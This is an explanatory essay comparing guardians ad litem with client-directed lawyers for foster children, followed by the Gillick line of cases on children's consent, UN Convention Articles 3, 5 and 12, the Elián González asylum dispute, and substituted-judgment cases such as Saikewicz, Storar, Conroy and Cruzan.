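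A guardian ad litem should have warned Leah at their first meeting that she could not promise to keep Leah's secrets. The guardian describes the Saturday visit in her report, along with Leah's wish to go home, and recommends that Leah stay in foster care while her mother gets treatment. The judge learns the most important fact in the case, but Leah has lost what she wanted by telling the truth, and she may hide it if another visit goes badly.

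A lawyer keeps the secret. Before arguing for what Leah wants, she asks her what would happen on a bad Saturday, warns her that the agency may find out anyway, and suggests asking for a return with daily alcohol tests or with an aunt living in the house. Leah may well agree. If she refuses, the lawyer argues for an immediate return with any honest evidence she has, such as Leah's falling school attendance since the move. The lawyer can challenge the caseworker's evidence, but she cannot tell the judge that the mother is sober.

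The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. A mother asleep on the sofa probably doesn't meet that test, but a mother who drives Leah home drunk every week might. Some states also require lawyers to report child abuse. Model Rule 1.14, on clients with diminished capacity, lets a lawyer take protective steps, such as asking for a guardian ad litem, when such a client faces substantial harm and cannot act in their own interest. Lawyers still argue about how to apply the rule. *Celebrating Progress in Practice and Policy* (2026), a message from the head of the National Association of Counsel for Children, lists the rule among the subjects of a March 2026 ethics symposium.

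Supporters of guardians ad litem can point out that Gerald stood to lose his liberty, while Leah may lose protection that she needs. Neglected children often feel responsible for their parents, and a skilful lawyer might get Leah returned to a home where she goes hungry. A guardian also spares Leah the burden of choosing, since she can tell her mother that somebody else made the recommendation.

Supporters of lawyers answer that the agency and the judge are already concerned with Leah's best interests. If her only representative also focuses on her best interests, nobody argues her side. A guardian's recommendation also depends on the same contestable forecasts and values as the judgment in *Painter*. And agencies make mistakes that only a lawyer can take to a higher court. Hughey (2026), who entered foster care at fourteen, describes in a letter to the Washington Times how a caseworker tried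 to force him out of care after he moved to another state. His lawyer appealed and won.

Some of the advocates overstate their case. Natalece Washington of NACC says "judges can only hear their voice if they have an attorney", but a guardian's report normally tells the judge what the child wants, although the guardian is not allowed to argue for it. The lawyer's role is also easier to defend when somebody else has to find out about Saturdays. If Leah has only one representative and the agency is careless, confidentiality could leave the judge with a false picture of her home.

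### Hybrid roles and the English pairing

Some American courts appoint one lawyer to do both jobs, which works until the child's wishes and the lawyer's opinion differ. Leah would then have confided in someone she took for her own lawyer, who would have to decide whether to tell the judge. As a compromise, the American Bar Association's 2003 standards for custody cases allow a lawyer who argues for a child's best interests to act on the child's secret without revealing it, for example by looking for other evidence of a parent's drug use. Leah's lawyer could find a neighbour who saw her mother on Saturday, though Leah would probably guess how the lawyer knew to ask.

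Another solution is to appoint both a lawyer and a guardian ad litem. New Hampshire began doing this for some children in January 2026, according to Connecticut Public's *With new year comes new attorneys for NH kids* (2026). It started with sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds in institutions and planned to add younger children in institutions. Children who live with a parent or in a foster home do not get a lawyer automatically, but judges can now appoint one more easily.

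England's standard arrangement has long been to give a child in care proceedings both a guardian and a solicitor. When a local authority asks a court to take a child into care, the court must appoint a children's guardian unless it is satisfied that the child does not need one. The guardian is a trained social worker who is independent of the local authority. The solicitor normally takes instructions from the guardian. If Leah disagreed with her guardian, the solicitor would have to consider whether she understood enough to give instructions herself. If she did, the solicitor would argue for her return, while the guardian continued to advise the court against it.

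The judge would hear both cases in full, but the arrangement costs more than a single representative. It also leaves an important decision to the solicitor, who may have worked with the guardian for months before finding the child's instructions inconvenient.

### Children too young to instruct

Many children in foster care are too young to instruct a lawyer. The American Bar Association's 1996 standards for abuse and neglect cases direct their lawyers to argue for the children's legal interests, such as prompt services or visits with a sibling, and to determine those interests by objective criteria rather than by the lawyer's own idea of a good childhood. If an older child wants something that would be seriously harmful, the lawyer may ask for a separate guardian ad litem. The lawyer still argues for what the child wants, and must not explain the request for a guardian in a way that undermines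 the child's position.

The Uniform Law Commission's 2006 act on representing children lets courts choose between a child's attorney, who follows the child's instructions, and a "best interests attorney", who does not. When a child cannot or will not give directions on an issue, the child's attorney may argue for the child's best interests (if this doesn't contradict what the child has said), take no position, or ask for a best-interests representative. The bar association disliked giving courts this choice. Under its own 2011 model act, the child's lawyer is client-directed and uses substituted judgment when the child cannot direct the case. NACC now uses "children's attorney" interchangeably with "client-directed attorney".

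These rules work reasonably well for a five-year-old who knows that she wants to see her brother but doesn't understand what adoption means. Her lawyer can follow her wishes about visits and use another standard for the adoption. For a newborn, substituted judgment can be little more than a judgment about best interests.

### Three evaluations

Researchers usually judge these representatives by "permanency", meaning that a child leaves foster care to return to a parent or to live with an adoptive family or permanent guardian. Permanency is easy to count, but a quick return to a dangerous home qualifies as a success, and the measure doesn't show whether the child felt heard.

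The largest evaluation of CASA volunteers comes from Texas. Courts do not assign volunteers at random, and *Who gets a CASA volunteer?*, a study of 32,349 Texas children, treats this selection as a serious threat to any comparison between children with and without volunteers. If volunteers get the hardest cases, the children they serve will leave care more slowly whatever the volunteers do. In *The effect of CASA on child welfare permanency outcomes*, Cynthia Osborne and colleagues tried to correct for this among 31,754 children. They estimated each child's chance of getting a volunteer and gave more weight to children who were unlikely to be in the group they ended up in. A child who had a 20% chance and got a volunteer counts five times, while one who had an 80% chance and got a volunteer counts 1.25 times. This weighting makes the groups with and without volunteers alike in everything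 the researchers recorded.

Even after this correction, children with volunteers had significantly lower odds of permanency. They were less likely to return to their parents, though those who didn't return were more likely to be adopted. Those who were neither returned nor adopted were less likely to go to a relative as permanent guardian. Weighting cannot correct for anything missing from the records, such as a judge's hunch that a family is about to fall apart. According to NCCPR (2019), a campaign group hostile to the programme, Texas CASA commissioned and paid for the study, so sponsorship is unlikely to explain the bad result.

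Kathleen LaValle, the president of Dallas CASA, replied that judges, not volunteers, decide how children leave care. That is true, but volunteers make recommendations to influence judges. A better defence would be that some volunteers notice dangers and rightly delay a child's return home, since a study of exits from care cannot distinguish these delays from unnecessary ones. OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, reviewed the wider literature and found that nearly all studies that looked at adoption reported more adoptions among children with volunteers. Other results were mixed, although most studies that discussed well-being reported that families received more services.

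The best-known evidence for lawyers is *Expediting Permanency* (Zinn and Slowriver, 2008), which evaluated a project in Palm Beach County, Florida, that gave children aged twelve and under a lawyer bound by their expressed interests. It compared 1,201 represented children with 132 whom the project had to turn away because its parent organisation had once represented a relative, perhaps the mother in a divorce. The table shows how fast the represented children left care relative to the others. A figure of 1.38 means they were leaving at 1.38 times the others' rate at any given time.

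| How the child left care | Agency records | Court records |
|---|---|---|
| Return to parents | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.23 (not significant) |
| Long-term custody | 3.53 | 1.73 |
| Adoptive family or guardian | 2.77 | 2.94 |
| All permanent homes together | 1.38 | 1.59 |

The comparison is clever because a conflict of interest at a legal-aid office seems unrelated to how quickly a child finds a home, although parents who have already needed a lawyer for a divorce or domestic violence may differ from other parents. The 132 children also came from only 72 families and were older on average, though Zinn and Slowriver adjusted for age. The two sets of records differed on how a quarter of the children had left care, which probably explains the large gap in the custody figures. The Center for the Rights of Abused Children's *Preliminary Toolkit Counsel for Children* (2026), an advocacy document,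 says that children with lawyers reached permanency at rates "up to 3.5 times greater". In the Palm Beach results, only the custody figure from the agency's records is that high.

The represented children were about four years old on average. Their lawyers filed petitions to end parents' rights and looked for adoptive families, which few children that young would ask for. Judges and other lawyers thought the project kept cases moving. It filed 46.5% more motions, and judges did not reject a larger share of them. Social workers were warier, and one doubted that the project "really believes that people can change". The study is decent evidence that energetic lawyers with small caseloads speed up adoption, but much weaker evidence about the effects of following a child's wishes.

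In *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children* (2016), Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues used the strongest design of the three studies but asked a narrower question. They randomly assigned 264 lawyers in Georgia and Washington State to training or business as usual. The trained lawyers had two days of instruction in six skills, such as assessing a child's safety, then regular coaching for about two and a half years. Court staff assigned cases by rotation, and the lawyers represented 4,274 children. The researchers found no overall effect of training on permanency in either state, or on how often children changed placement. However, the study was too small to detect modest effects, and about half of the children had not reached permanency when it ended.

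In Washington, children with trained lawyers were 40% more likely to reach permanency within six months. The training had no such effect in Georgia. Washington's lawyers were client-directed, while Georgia's had a mixture of roles, and the Washington group also attended far more of the coaching. The Washington finding is encouraging, but it comes from one part of a trial that found no overall effect, so another trial should repeat it before anyone relies on it. However, QIC-ChildRep, the federally funded centre behind the training, also found that trained Washington lawyers reported less agreement between their advocacy and the child's wishes than untrained ones did. The training may have made them more honest about the gap or more willing to act on their own judgment.

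None of the three studies compares a guardian ad litem with an expressed-wishes lawyer for similar children.

### Law and funding in 2026

O'Donnell (2026), in the NACC report *Federal Fiscal Impact of Access to Counsel for Foster Children*, counts thirteen states, including Florida, Texas and Illinois, that do not guarantee every child a lawyer throughout a case. According to NACC, over 57,000 foster children in those states have no lawyer. Washington is also on the list, but it has been extending lawyers to every county since 2022 under a law its legislature passed after early results from a pilot, according to Washington Courts.

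In 2021 Arizona required client-directed lawyers in all child-protection cases. A later bill would have made guardians ad litem mandatory and client-directed lawyers optional, but its sponsor amended it in response to what NACC calls "significant opposition". In Congress, Representative Mary Gay Scanlon has introduced a Right to Representation Act to help guarantee lawyers nationwide.

Federal money is unreliable for both kinds of representative. National CASA/GAL (2025) reported that the Justice Department cancelled three CASA grants without warning in April 2025 and restored them that August after an appeal. Eisner (2026) reported for NPR that more than 25,000 unaccompanied immigrant children lost legal protections when the federal contract that paid for their lawyers expired in July 2026.

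The federal government reimburses half the cost of a foster child's lawyer, but only if the child's family was poor enough to meet an income test based on 1996 welfare rules. About 35% of foster children in the thirteen states qualify, so federal money would cover less than a fifth of the total cost there. O'Donnell estimates that a lawyer costs about $2,019 per child per year and shortens time in care by 16% to 30%, which would save the federal government $68 million to $145 million a year after it pays its share of the lawyers' cost. The calculation values each day saved at the full average cost of a day in care, and O'Donnell acknowledges that the true saving may be smaller. Palm Beach's lawyers cost more, at nearly $5,000 per child. Zinn and Slowriver estimated that each extra day of permanency cost the public at least $32, including adoption subsidies.

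## Gillick and a child's right to be heard

A lawyer who follows a child's instructions can argue for what the child wants, but the judge still decides. In 1985 Britain's highest court went further and held that some children under sixteen could consent to their own medical treatment.

### Mrs Gillick's daughters

In December 1980 the British health department told doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under sixteen without her parents' knowledge, but only after trying to persuade her to involve them. Victoria Gillick wrote to her local health authority to "formally FORBID" its staff to give her four daughters contraceptive or abortion advice without her consent. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for a doctor's clinical judgment, and she sued. She wanted the courts to recognise a parent's absolute veto, although nobody suggested that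 any of her daughters was likely to ask for the pill.

Victoria Gillick lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal and lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords (*Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another*, 1985). Five of the nine judges who heard the case across the three courts sided with her.

Lord Fraser and Lord Scarman, who wrote the main speeches for the majority, began with Blackstone's view that parents have power over children because they have duties to them. On that view, the power should last only as long as the child needs it. They borrowed Lord Denning's description of custody as a "dwindling right", which "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice". The Court of Appeal had preferred a fixed age of sixteen because it gave certainty. Scarman accepted some uncertainty because children grow up gradually, which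 he thought made a fixed line artificial.

Under Scarman's test, a parent's right to decide about a treatment ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what is proposed. Whether a child meets this test depends on the decision, as an adult's capacity does. Fraser thought it almost absurd to suggest that a fifteen-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. For contraception, Scarman expected a girl to appreciate the health risks of sex at her age, the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion, and what her choice might do to her relationship with her parents.

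Fraser set five conditions for a doctor to prescribe contraception to a girl without her parents' consent. She must understand the advice, and the doctor must be unable to persuade her to tell her parents or let him tell them. She must be very likely to have sex with or without contraception, her health must be likely to suffer without it, and her best interests must require the doctor to act without her parents' consent. Only the first condition concerns her understanding. On Fraser's approach, a girl gets the pill largely because a doctor thinks it is best for her, while on Scarman's the decision is hers. The judges did not have to choose between these approaches because Mrs Gillick lost under both.

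Lord Templeman, dissenting, agreed that an intelligent fifteen-year-old could consent to having her tonsils removed, but thought no girl under sixteen was competent to decide about sex and contraception. He also pointed out that a clinic doctor knows only what the girl chooses to tell him. This is a fair objection to Fraser's conditions, which require the doctor to judge her home life and her future conduct. Lord Brandon, the other dissenter, thought contraceptive treatment unlawful even with the parents' agreement, because a man who had sex with a girl under sixteen committed a crime. He would have answered "Wait till you are 16" to a girl who threatened to have sex anyway.

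### Saying no to treatment

Scarman's speech seemed to imply that a child who understood a treatment could also refuse it, but the courts soon decided otherwise. In *Re R (A Minor)* (1992), a fifteen-year-old who could make rational decisions only at some times refused medication, and the Court of Appeal held that a court could override her. Her fluctuating capacity made that a fairly easy case. A harder one followed in 1992, when a sixteen-year-old with anorexia refused to move to a specialist hospital. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a court, or anyone with parental responsibility for her, could consent to treatment she had refused.

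Lord Donaldson, who presided, compared consent to a flak jacket that protects a doctor from legal action. A doctor needs only one consent, which can come from a competent child, a parent or a court. A competent child can therefore consent against her parents' wishes, but if she refuses, the doctor can still seek consent from a parent or a court. Mills, in *Anorexic girl loses appeal*, quotes Donaldson's view that good parenting means "giving minors as much rope as they can handle".

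Two teenage Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood transfusions challenged this position in 2021. E needed her appendix removed and had a "very theoretical" chance of bleeding to death. F, aged seventeen and a half, had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident. Judges accepted that both were competent but authorised transfusions in an emergency, which never arose. According to *E & F (Minors)* (2021), a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the Court of Appeal refused to presume in favour of a mature teenager's decision. A judge must give weight to that decision and to the preservation of life, but must rule according to the teenager's welfare. The tiny risk in E's case supports arguments both for and against the order. The order was unlikely to affect her, but it overrode a sincere religious choice to prevent something that would almost certainly never happen.

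A 2026 case went further. GH, a fifteen-year-old with leukaemia, had already agreed to treatment, but the hospital obtained a court order in case she changed her mind. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity Report*, suggest that such cases might show *Gillick* "crumbling as a meaningful concept". They also note that the psychiatrist, and apparently the judge, presumed GH competent unless shown otherwise, whereas the usual approach requires the child to prove competence. If other courts do the same, more children will count as competent, but their competence will matter less.

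Capable teenagers have more success when the dispute is not about treatment. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Capacity Report*, describe a seventeen-year-old, G, whose local authority wanted to take him by force from a hospital ward to a placement he had rejected. G had repeatedly threatened to harm himself. The judge refused, mainly because G was too old for the statute to allow the authority to take him into care. She also said that force would not be in his best interests, and G's guardian agreed with him.

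The best argument for treating a child's consent and refusal differently is that a mistaken refusal can do more harm. Doctors only offer treatment they think will help, so a child who wrongly consents has some protection, while one who wrongly refuses may die. But a child can hardly understand a treatment without understanding what happens if she goes without it. If adults honour her choice only when it matches the doctor's, her competence has little effect on the decision.

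### The age at which adolescents reason like adults

Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell ran the classic study of children's treatment decisions in 1982. They gave 96 people, aged nine, fourteen, eighteen or twenty-one, hypothetical dilemmas about diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bed-wetting. The fourteen-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The main exception was the epilepsy dilemma, in which more of them refused a drug, apparently because of its effects on appearance. The nine-year-olds understood less and gave poorer reasons, but they mostly chose the same sensible options.

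Dutch researchers led by Irma Hein later assessed 161 young patients whom doctors had invited to join real medical studies. Those over about eleven were generally competent to decide whether to take part, while those under about nine and a half generally were not. Refusing treatment is a different decision, however. In 2019 Grace Icenogle and colleagues reported tests of more than 5,000 people aged ten to thirty in eleven countries. Participants' reasoning in calm conditions reached adult levels at around sixteen, but their self-restraint kept developing after eighteen.

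These findings support *Gillick* on consent, since a fixed age of sixteen would exclude many adolescents who reason about treatment much as adults do. They are weaker evidence for a right to refuse. Weithorn and Campbell's participants were healthy and bright, and had nothing at stake, while a teenager refusing treatment may be frightened, in pain or suffering from an illness that affects what she wants. But the law lets adults in that state refuse treatment if they have capacity. English law therefore treats a competent seventeen-year-old differently because of her age, not her reasoning. Ruck Keene and colleagues admit that lawyers are "still struggling to explain why and how".

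### Articles 3, 5 and 12

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, four years after *Gillick*. Three of its articles address the same problem as *Gillick* for every kind of decision, though none gives a child the final say.

Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. Article 5 protects parents' right to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities", an idea close to Denning's dwindling right. Article 12 gives any child who can form views the right to express them freely on all matters affecting the child, and adults must give those views "due weight" according to the child's age and maturity. In court, the child can speak directly or through a representative.

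The committee that monitors the treaty publishes guidance called general comments, which do not bind states. General Comment 12 (2009) tells states to presume that a child can form views and discourages them from setting a minimum age. A four-year-old cannot compare two treatments, but she can say that she is terrified of needles, and a doctor working out what is best for her needs to know that. General Comment 14 (2013) says that nobody can apply Article 3 correctly without respecting Article 12. It also requires a decision-maker who departs from a child's views to explain why.

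A judge applying the articles together would find out what the child thinks, assess how well the child understands the matter, and weigh the child's views with everything else that affects the child's interests. As the child matures, those views gain weight and the parents' guidance turns into advice. The weak point is that an adult assesses the child's maturity and decides how much weight the child's views get. An adult who finds a child's choice foolish can easily take it as proof of immaturity, and nothing in the articles prevents this.

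A newer comment, number 27, will cover children's access to justice. The committee was still drafting it in February 2026, according to the University of Geneva's *The Right of the Child to Access Justice and Effective Remedy* (2026). Child Rights Connect (2025) reports that children consulted on the draft said they rarely seek justice because they fear how adults will see the problem. In its *Submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2025), Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) wants the committee to clarify when a state must appoint a guardian ad litem because parents have failed to act in a child's best interests.

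### Lundy's test and the boy in Ghana

Laura Lundy, a children's-rights scholar in Belfast, argued in 2007 that schools and officials tended to reduce Article 12 to letting children speak. She identified four things a child needs: space (a safe opportunity to form and express a view), voice (whatever help the child needs to express it), audience (a person responsible for listening who does so) and influence (an effect on the decision where appropriate). A judge who listens to a child after already deciding on the order has provided the first three at most.

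The case of S, a teenager from London, shows how hard it is to detect influence. His parents were worried about violence, stolen phones and knives. According to The Transparency Project's *Boy left in Ghana rehearing* (2025), they tricked him into visiting Ghana in early 2024 and left him in a boarding school. He had no chance to object until he contacted solicitors in London. The Court of Appeal's *S (Wardship)* (2025) records that the solicitors accepted his instructions directly. They asked the High Court to order his parents to bring him home.

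The first judge refused, but S won an appeal and a new hearing. The appeal judges nevertheless rejected his lawyers' argument that a court needs "clear and compelling reasons" to override a Gillick-competent child. They held that, outside consent to medical treatment, "Gillick-competent" is only a convenient label for a child mature enough to have a view worth weighing. Sunshine Radio's *Teenager tricked into moving to Ghana should stay until GCSEs finished* reports that in October 2025 another judge accepted that S felt "tricked" and "abandoned" but decided that he should stay in Ghana at least until he finished his GCSEs, the exams English pupils usually take at sixteen.

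S may have had some influence even though he lost, since Article 12 requires adults to weigh a child's view, not to obey it. The judge may have mentioned S's exams partly because S wanted so badly to come home, or simply because moving school before them is a bad idea. The same doubt arises when a child wins, because the judge might have made the same order without asking. The most practical check is whether the decision-maker gives the child reasons that address what the child said, which General Comment 12 also requires. GH's judge wrote her a letter explaining his decision about her leukaemia treatment.

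In 2024 the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body, published an analysis of court records from disputes between parents in England and Wales. It found no sign of formal participation for about half of the children. Some of these children may have had a say informally, perhaps in an agreement their parents reached. But a single conversation with a social worker could count as participation, and the records cannot show whether it changed anything.

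### Elián González's asylum form

In November 1999 a small boat carrying Cubans to the United States capsized off Florida. Elizabeth Gonzalez drowned, and fishermen rescued her five-year-old son, Elián. Immigration officials placed him with his great-uncle Lazaro in Miami. The Eleventh Circuit's *Gonzalez v. Reno* (2000) describes three nearly identical asylum applications that a Miami lawyer prepared. Lazaro signed two, and Elián, who had just turned six, signed the third in block letters (Carnegie, 2000). His father, Juan Miguel, who had stayed in Cuba, wanted him back and said that a six-year-old "cannot make a decision on his own".

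The immigration service first had to decide whether it had received a valid application. Its head concluded that a six-year-old could not apply for asylum against a parent's wishes, and that Elián's father, Juan Miguel, should speak for him. Another adult could step in only in special circumstances, such as government coercion of the parent or an exceptionally strong asylum claim. Lazaro said Cuba was coercing Juan Miguel. An official therefore interviewed Juan Miguel twice, the second time at a UN official's home near Havana and partly in writing, in case anyone was listening. She believed he really wanted his son. The agency also thought the asylum claim was weak, and treated all three forms as void.

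Lazaro sued as Elián's next friend. By statute "any alien" may apply for asylum, and the judges agreed that this included a six-year-old. But the statute did not specify how a child applies, and American courts then accepted an agency's reasonable way of filling such a gap (the Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2024). The judges therefore upheld the agency's decision, but made clear that they might have chosen differently. They worried about giving so much power to a parent living under a totalitarian government, and that the agency had assessed Elián's claim without interviewing him. They suggested that a child need not be able to "debate the merits of Marxism-Leninism" to describe what he is afraid of. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, and Elián went home with his father on 28 June 2000 (Eig, 2000, *The Case of Elian Gonzalez*).

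The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but has never ratified it, so Elián could not rely on Article 12. If he could have, someone would have had to give him the chance to speak, though his father might still have made the decision, because a right to be heard does not include a right to choose one's own representative. The officials carefully checked whether the father was speaking freely, but relied on relatives and lawyers to learn what Elián feared. Interviewing Elián probably wouldn't have changed the result, since the agency saw little in the claim that amounted to persecution. But it could have revealed a fear that nobody had written down, or shown that the words "afraid to return to Cuba" on the form came from a lawyer.

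### The burden of being asked

There is a reasonable case for not interviewing such a boy. Elián had just lost his mother and was living with relatives in Miami who badly wanted him to stay, so an interviewer might have learned more about their wishes than about his. Mark Painter, likewise, was living with his father in California when he said he wanted to stay there. A child who has to choose between two parents may feel guilty about the answer for years, and a parent who knows the judge will ask has a reason to coach, bribe or frighten the child.

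General Comment 12 answers part of this objection. A child has a right to speak but may decline, and adults should not interview a child more often than necessary. Asking a child for information is also different from asking the child to decide. When Judy Cashmore and Patrick Parkinson interviewed children of separated parents in Australia in the 2000s, most of the children wanted a say but did not want to make the decision themselves. A good interviewer can ask what a normal week is like, or what worries the child about moving, without asking which parent the child prefers.

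The danger of pressure is harder to remove, because the more weight a judge gives to a child's wishes, the more a parent gains by shaping them. This is a reason to prefer Article 12's "due weight" to Scarman's test in custody disputes, since a parent who controls a child with the final say controls the result. But it is a poor reason for not asking the child at all, because parents will still tell the court what the child wants, without anyone having checked.

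The English Court of Appeal heard an extreme case in 2025, in which two teenagers wanted their own solicitors because their court-appointed guardian was seeking orders they opposed. According to Casemine, a legal database, the first judge accepted that they were intelligent and Gillick competent, but refused their request because a parent had coerced them so severely that nobody could trust their instructions. The Court of Appeal let them have their solicitors, provided this did not delay the main hearing. The guardian could still tell the judge about the coercion, and the judge could give the teenagers' wishes less weight because of it.

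## Joseph Saikewicz and substituted judgment

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 when doctors found in April 1976 that he had an incurable leukaemia. He had lived in Massachusetts institutions since 1923, had an IQ of ten and communicated by gestures and grunts. He could not tell anyone whether he was in pain. In a famous 1977 decision, *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court tried to work out what he would have chosen for himself, although he had never had capacity.

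### Chemotherapy without an explanation

The school asked a probate court to appoint someone to decide whether Saikewicz should have chemotherapy. His two sisters, the only relatives anyone could find, preferred not to be involved. On 5 May the judge appointed a guardian ad litem, Patrick Melnik, who filed his report the next day.

Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 percent chance of a remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. Allowing for the chance of no remission, the average was roughly two and a half months, and treatment would bring several weeks of nausea, anaemia and a risk of fatal infection. Without treatment, Saikewicz would probably die within weeks or months, fairly painlessly. Some of the drugs had to run into a vein for twelve or twenty-four hours a day for up to five days. Saikewicz was physically strong, and the doctors expected him to pull at the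 lines unless staff tied him down. Being restrained could itself cause pneumonia.

Most people who can choose take the treatment. Melnik acknowledged this but said that they "know the reason for the pain and their hope makes it tolerable". Saikewicz would have felt the pain without knowing the reason for it. Melnik recommended that he not be treated, in his best interests, and both attending doctors and the judge agreed. The state's highest court upheld the order in July. Saikewicz died without pain on 4 September, and the court published its reasons the following year.

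The judges reasoned that a competent adult may refuse treatment that only prolongs dying, so a rule that Saikewicz must always have it would deny him a right that competent adults have. Somebody therefore had to exercise that right for him, following his own choice rather than what most people would choose. The judges defined his choice as the decision he would make if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". Most patients accept chemotherapy, but the judges thought the fair comparison was with people who knew only that something strange and painful was about to happen to them, perhaps under restraint, for reasons they could not understand.

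This is a convincing description of what chemotherapy would have been like for him, but much less convincing as a finding about what he would have chosen. Melnik and the probate judge had weighed benefits against burdens, which is the best-interests method, but the higher court credited them with seeking his "actual interests and preferences". A best-interests test would have given the same answer through nearly the same reasoning.

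Another weakness of the hearing was that nobody argued for treatment. On appeal, the school's side produced studies that cast doubt on whether patients over sixty do worse on chemotherapy, but the probate judge had never seen them. The court told judges in future cases to have the guardian ad litem present all reasonable arguments for treatment. *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody*, a guide for Massachusetts lawyers from the Committee for Public Counsel Services, still describes this duty. A guardian in that position argues for treatment whatever he thinks best, unlike the guardian who reports on a foster child.

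The court also insisted that judges should make these decisions. It rejected the approach New Jersey had taken in 1976, which let the family and doctors of Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman on a respirator, decide with a hospital ethics committee. Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that sending every such case to court would prolong the suffering of many very ill people. The court retreated somewhat in 1980, when it said in *In the Matter of Spring* that families and doctors would not always need a judge's permission first. That case concerned an elderly man on dialysis who had left no instructions but whose wife and son believed he would want to stop.

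### A gift from a lunatic's estate

Substituted judgment began with decisions about money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the English Chancery court considered an allowance for relatives of a man named Hinde, whom the law classed as a lunatic. Hinde had no duty to support them. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, reasoned that the court should not refuse to do what Hinde would probably have done, since a man of property was unlikely to want his close relatives to beg.

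That took only modest guesswork, because Hinde had once been sane and so had a family and habits to reason from. The gift came out of income he didn't need, and a mistake would have cost him little. American courts later applied the same reasoning to medical decisions about a person's body. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), Kentucky's highest court allowed surgeons to transplant a kidney from an intellectually disabled man to his brother, partly on the ground that losing his brother would hurt him more than losing the kidney.

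Louise Harmon (1990), in *Falling Off The Vine*, traced the doctrine from Hinde's estate to medical cases and argued that it had become a legal fiction. In a case like Saikewicz's, the judge makes the decision but, by saying "this is what he would have wanted", appears only to be carrying out someone else's. Presenting the decision as the patient's choice makes it harder to ask for the judge's own reasons.

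### Three standards in order

Johnson and Cerminara (2025) write in *Best Interests and Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment* that American courts normally rank the standards for surrogate decisions. A surrogate first follows any instructions the patient gave while competent. If none fit, the surrogate infers a choice from the patient's values and past remarks. The best-interests standard comes last. States have disagreed about how much evidence each step requires.

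In 1981 the New York Court of Appeals decided *Eichner v. Dillon* together with another case. Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, lost all awareness after his heart stopped during a hernia operation. When his community discussed the Quinlan case in 1976, he had said he would want none of this "extraordinary business" for himself, and he repeated this two months before he went into hospital. The court held that anyone who wants to stop life-sustaining treatment based on such statements must prove them by clear and convincing evidence, the highest standard in civil cases. It found that Fox's solemn and repeated statements met that standard.

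John Storar, the other patient, was 52, with a mental age of about eighteen months and terminal bladder cancer. His mother, who visited almost every day, wanted to stop his blood transfusions because he plainly disliked them. The lower courts had tried to work out what he would have chosen, as in Massachusetts. The Court of Appeals thought this was unrealistic and quoted an expert who compared it to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" It treated Storar as an infant, for whom a parent may not refuse lifesaving treatment, and ruled that the transfusions should have continued.

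The courts in Saikewicz and Storar reached opposite results in similar cases, and the medical facts explain much of the difference. Chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz sicker at once, whereas after a transfusion Storar had the energy to shower, take walks and steal cigarette butts. A careful judge applying only the best-interests standard could have ruled as both courts did. But the New York court's reasoning in Storar also left no obvious way to stop a painful treatment for anyone who had never had capacity. The state legislature later allowed guardians of people with intellectual disabilities to stop treatment under certain conditions, and in 2010 it gave that power to relatives of other patients.

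The New Jersey Supreme Court took a middle course for elderly nursing-home residents in *Conroy, Matter of* (1985). Claire Conroy, who was 84 and had severe dementia, was fed through a tube in her nose. She moaned when nurses moved her and sometimes smiled when they combed her hair, and her doctors could not say whether she was in pain. Her nephew and guardian wanted the tube removed. He had earlier refused an amputation that surgeons said she needed to survive, because he was sure she would not have wanted it, and she had survived without it. The court set out three tests, which *Matter of Peter by Johanning* restated two years later. Under the subjective test, treatment may stop if the patient clearly would have refused it. Under the limited-objective test, some trustworthy evidence of refusal is enough if the burdens of life with the treatment markedly outweigh its benefits. The pure-objective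 test requires no evidence of the patient's wishes, but the pain must be so severe that treatment is inhumane. Conroy had died by the time of the ruling, and the court found that the evidence had not satisfied any of the tests.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question of proof in *Cruzan* (1990). Nancy Cruzan had been unconscious since a car crash in Missouri in 1983, and her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. The trial judge accepted this evidence and authorised the parents' request, but the Missouri Supreme Court reversed the decision because it thought the remarks unreliable. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution allows but does not require a state to demand clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes. Chief Justice Rehnquist argued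 that a mistaken decision to continue treatment can be corrected later, unlike a mistaken decision to stop it. Justice Brennan replied that someone who would have hated such an existence could not get those years back either. More of Cruzan's friends then came forward with similar memories, a judge found the evidence sufficient, and she died that December.

| Approach | Strong evidence of refusal | Some evidence | No evidence |
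|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1977 | Treatment stops | Judge estimates the patient's choice | Judge estimates it, allowing for the patient's incapacity |
| New York, 1981, and Missouri, 1990 | Treatment stops | Treatment continues | Treatment continues |
| New Jersey, 1985 | Treatment stops | Treatment stops if burdens markedly outweigh benefits | Treatment stops only if severe pain makes it inhumane |

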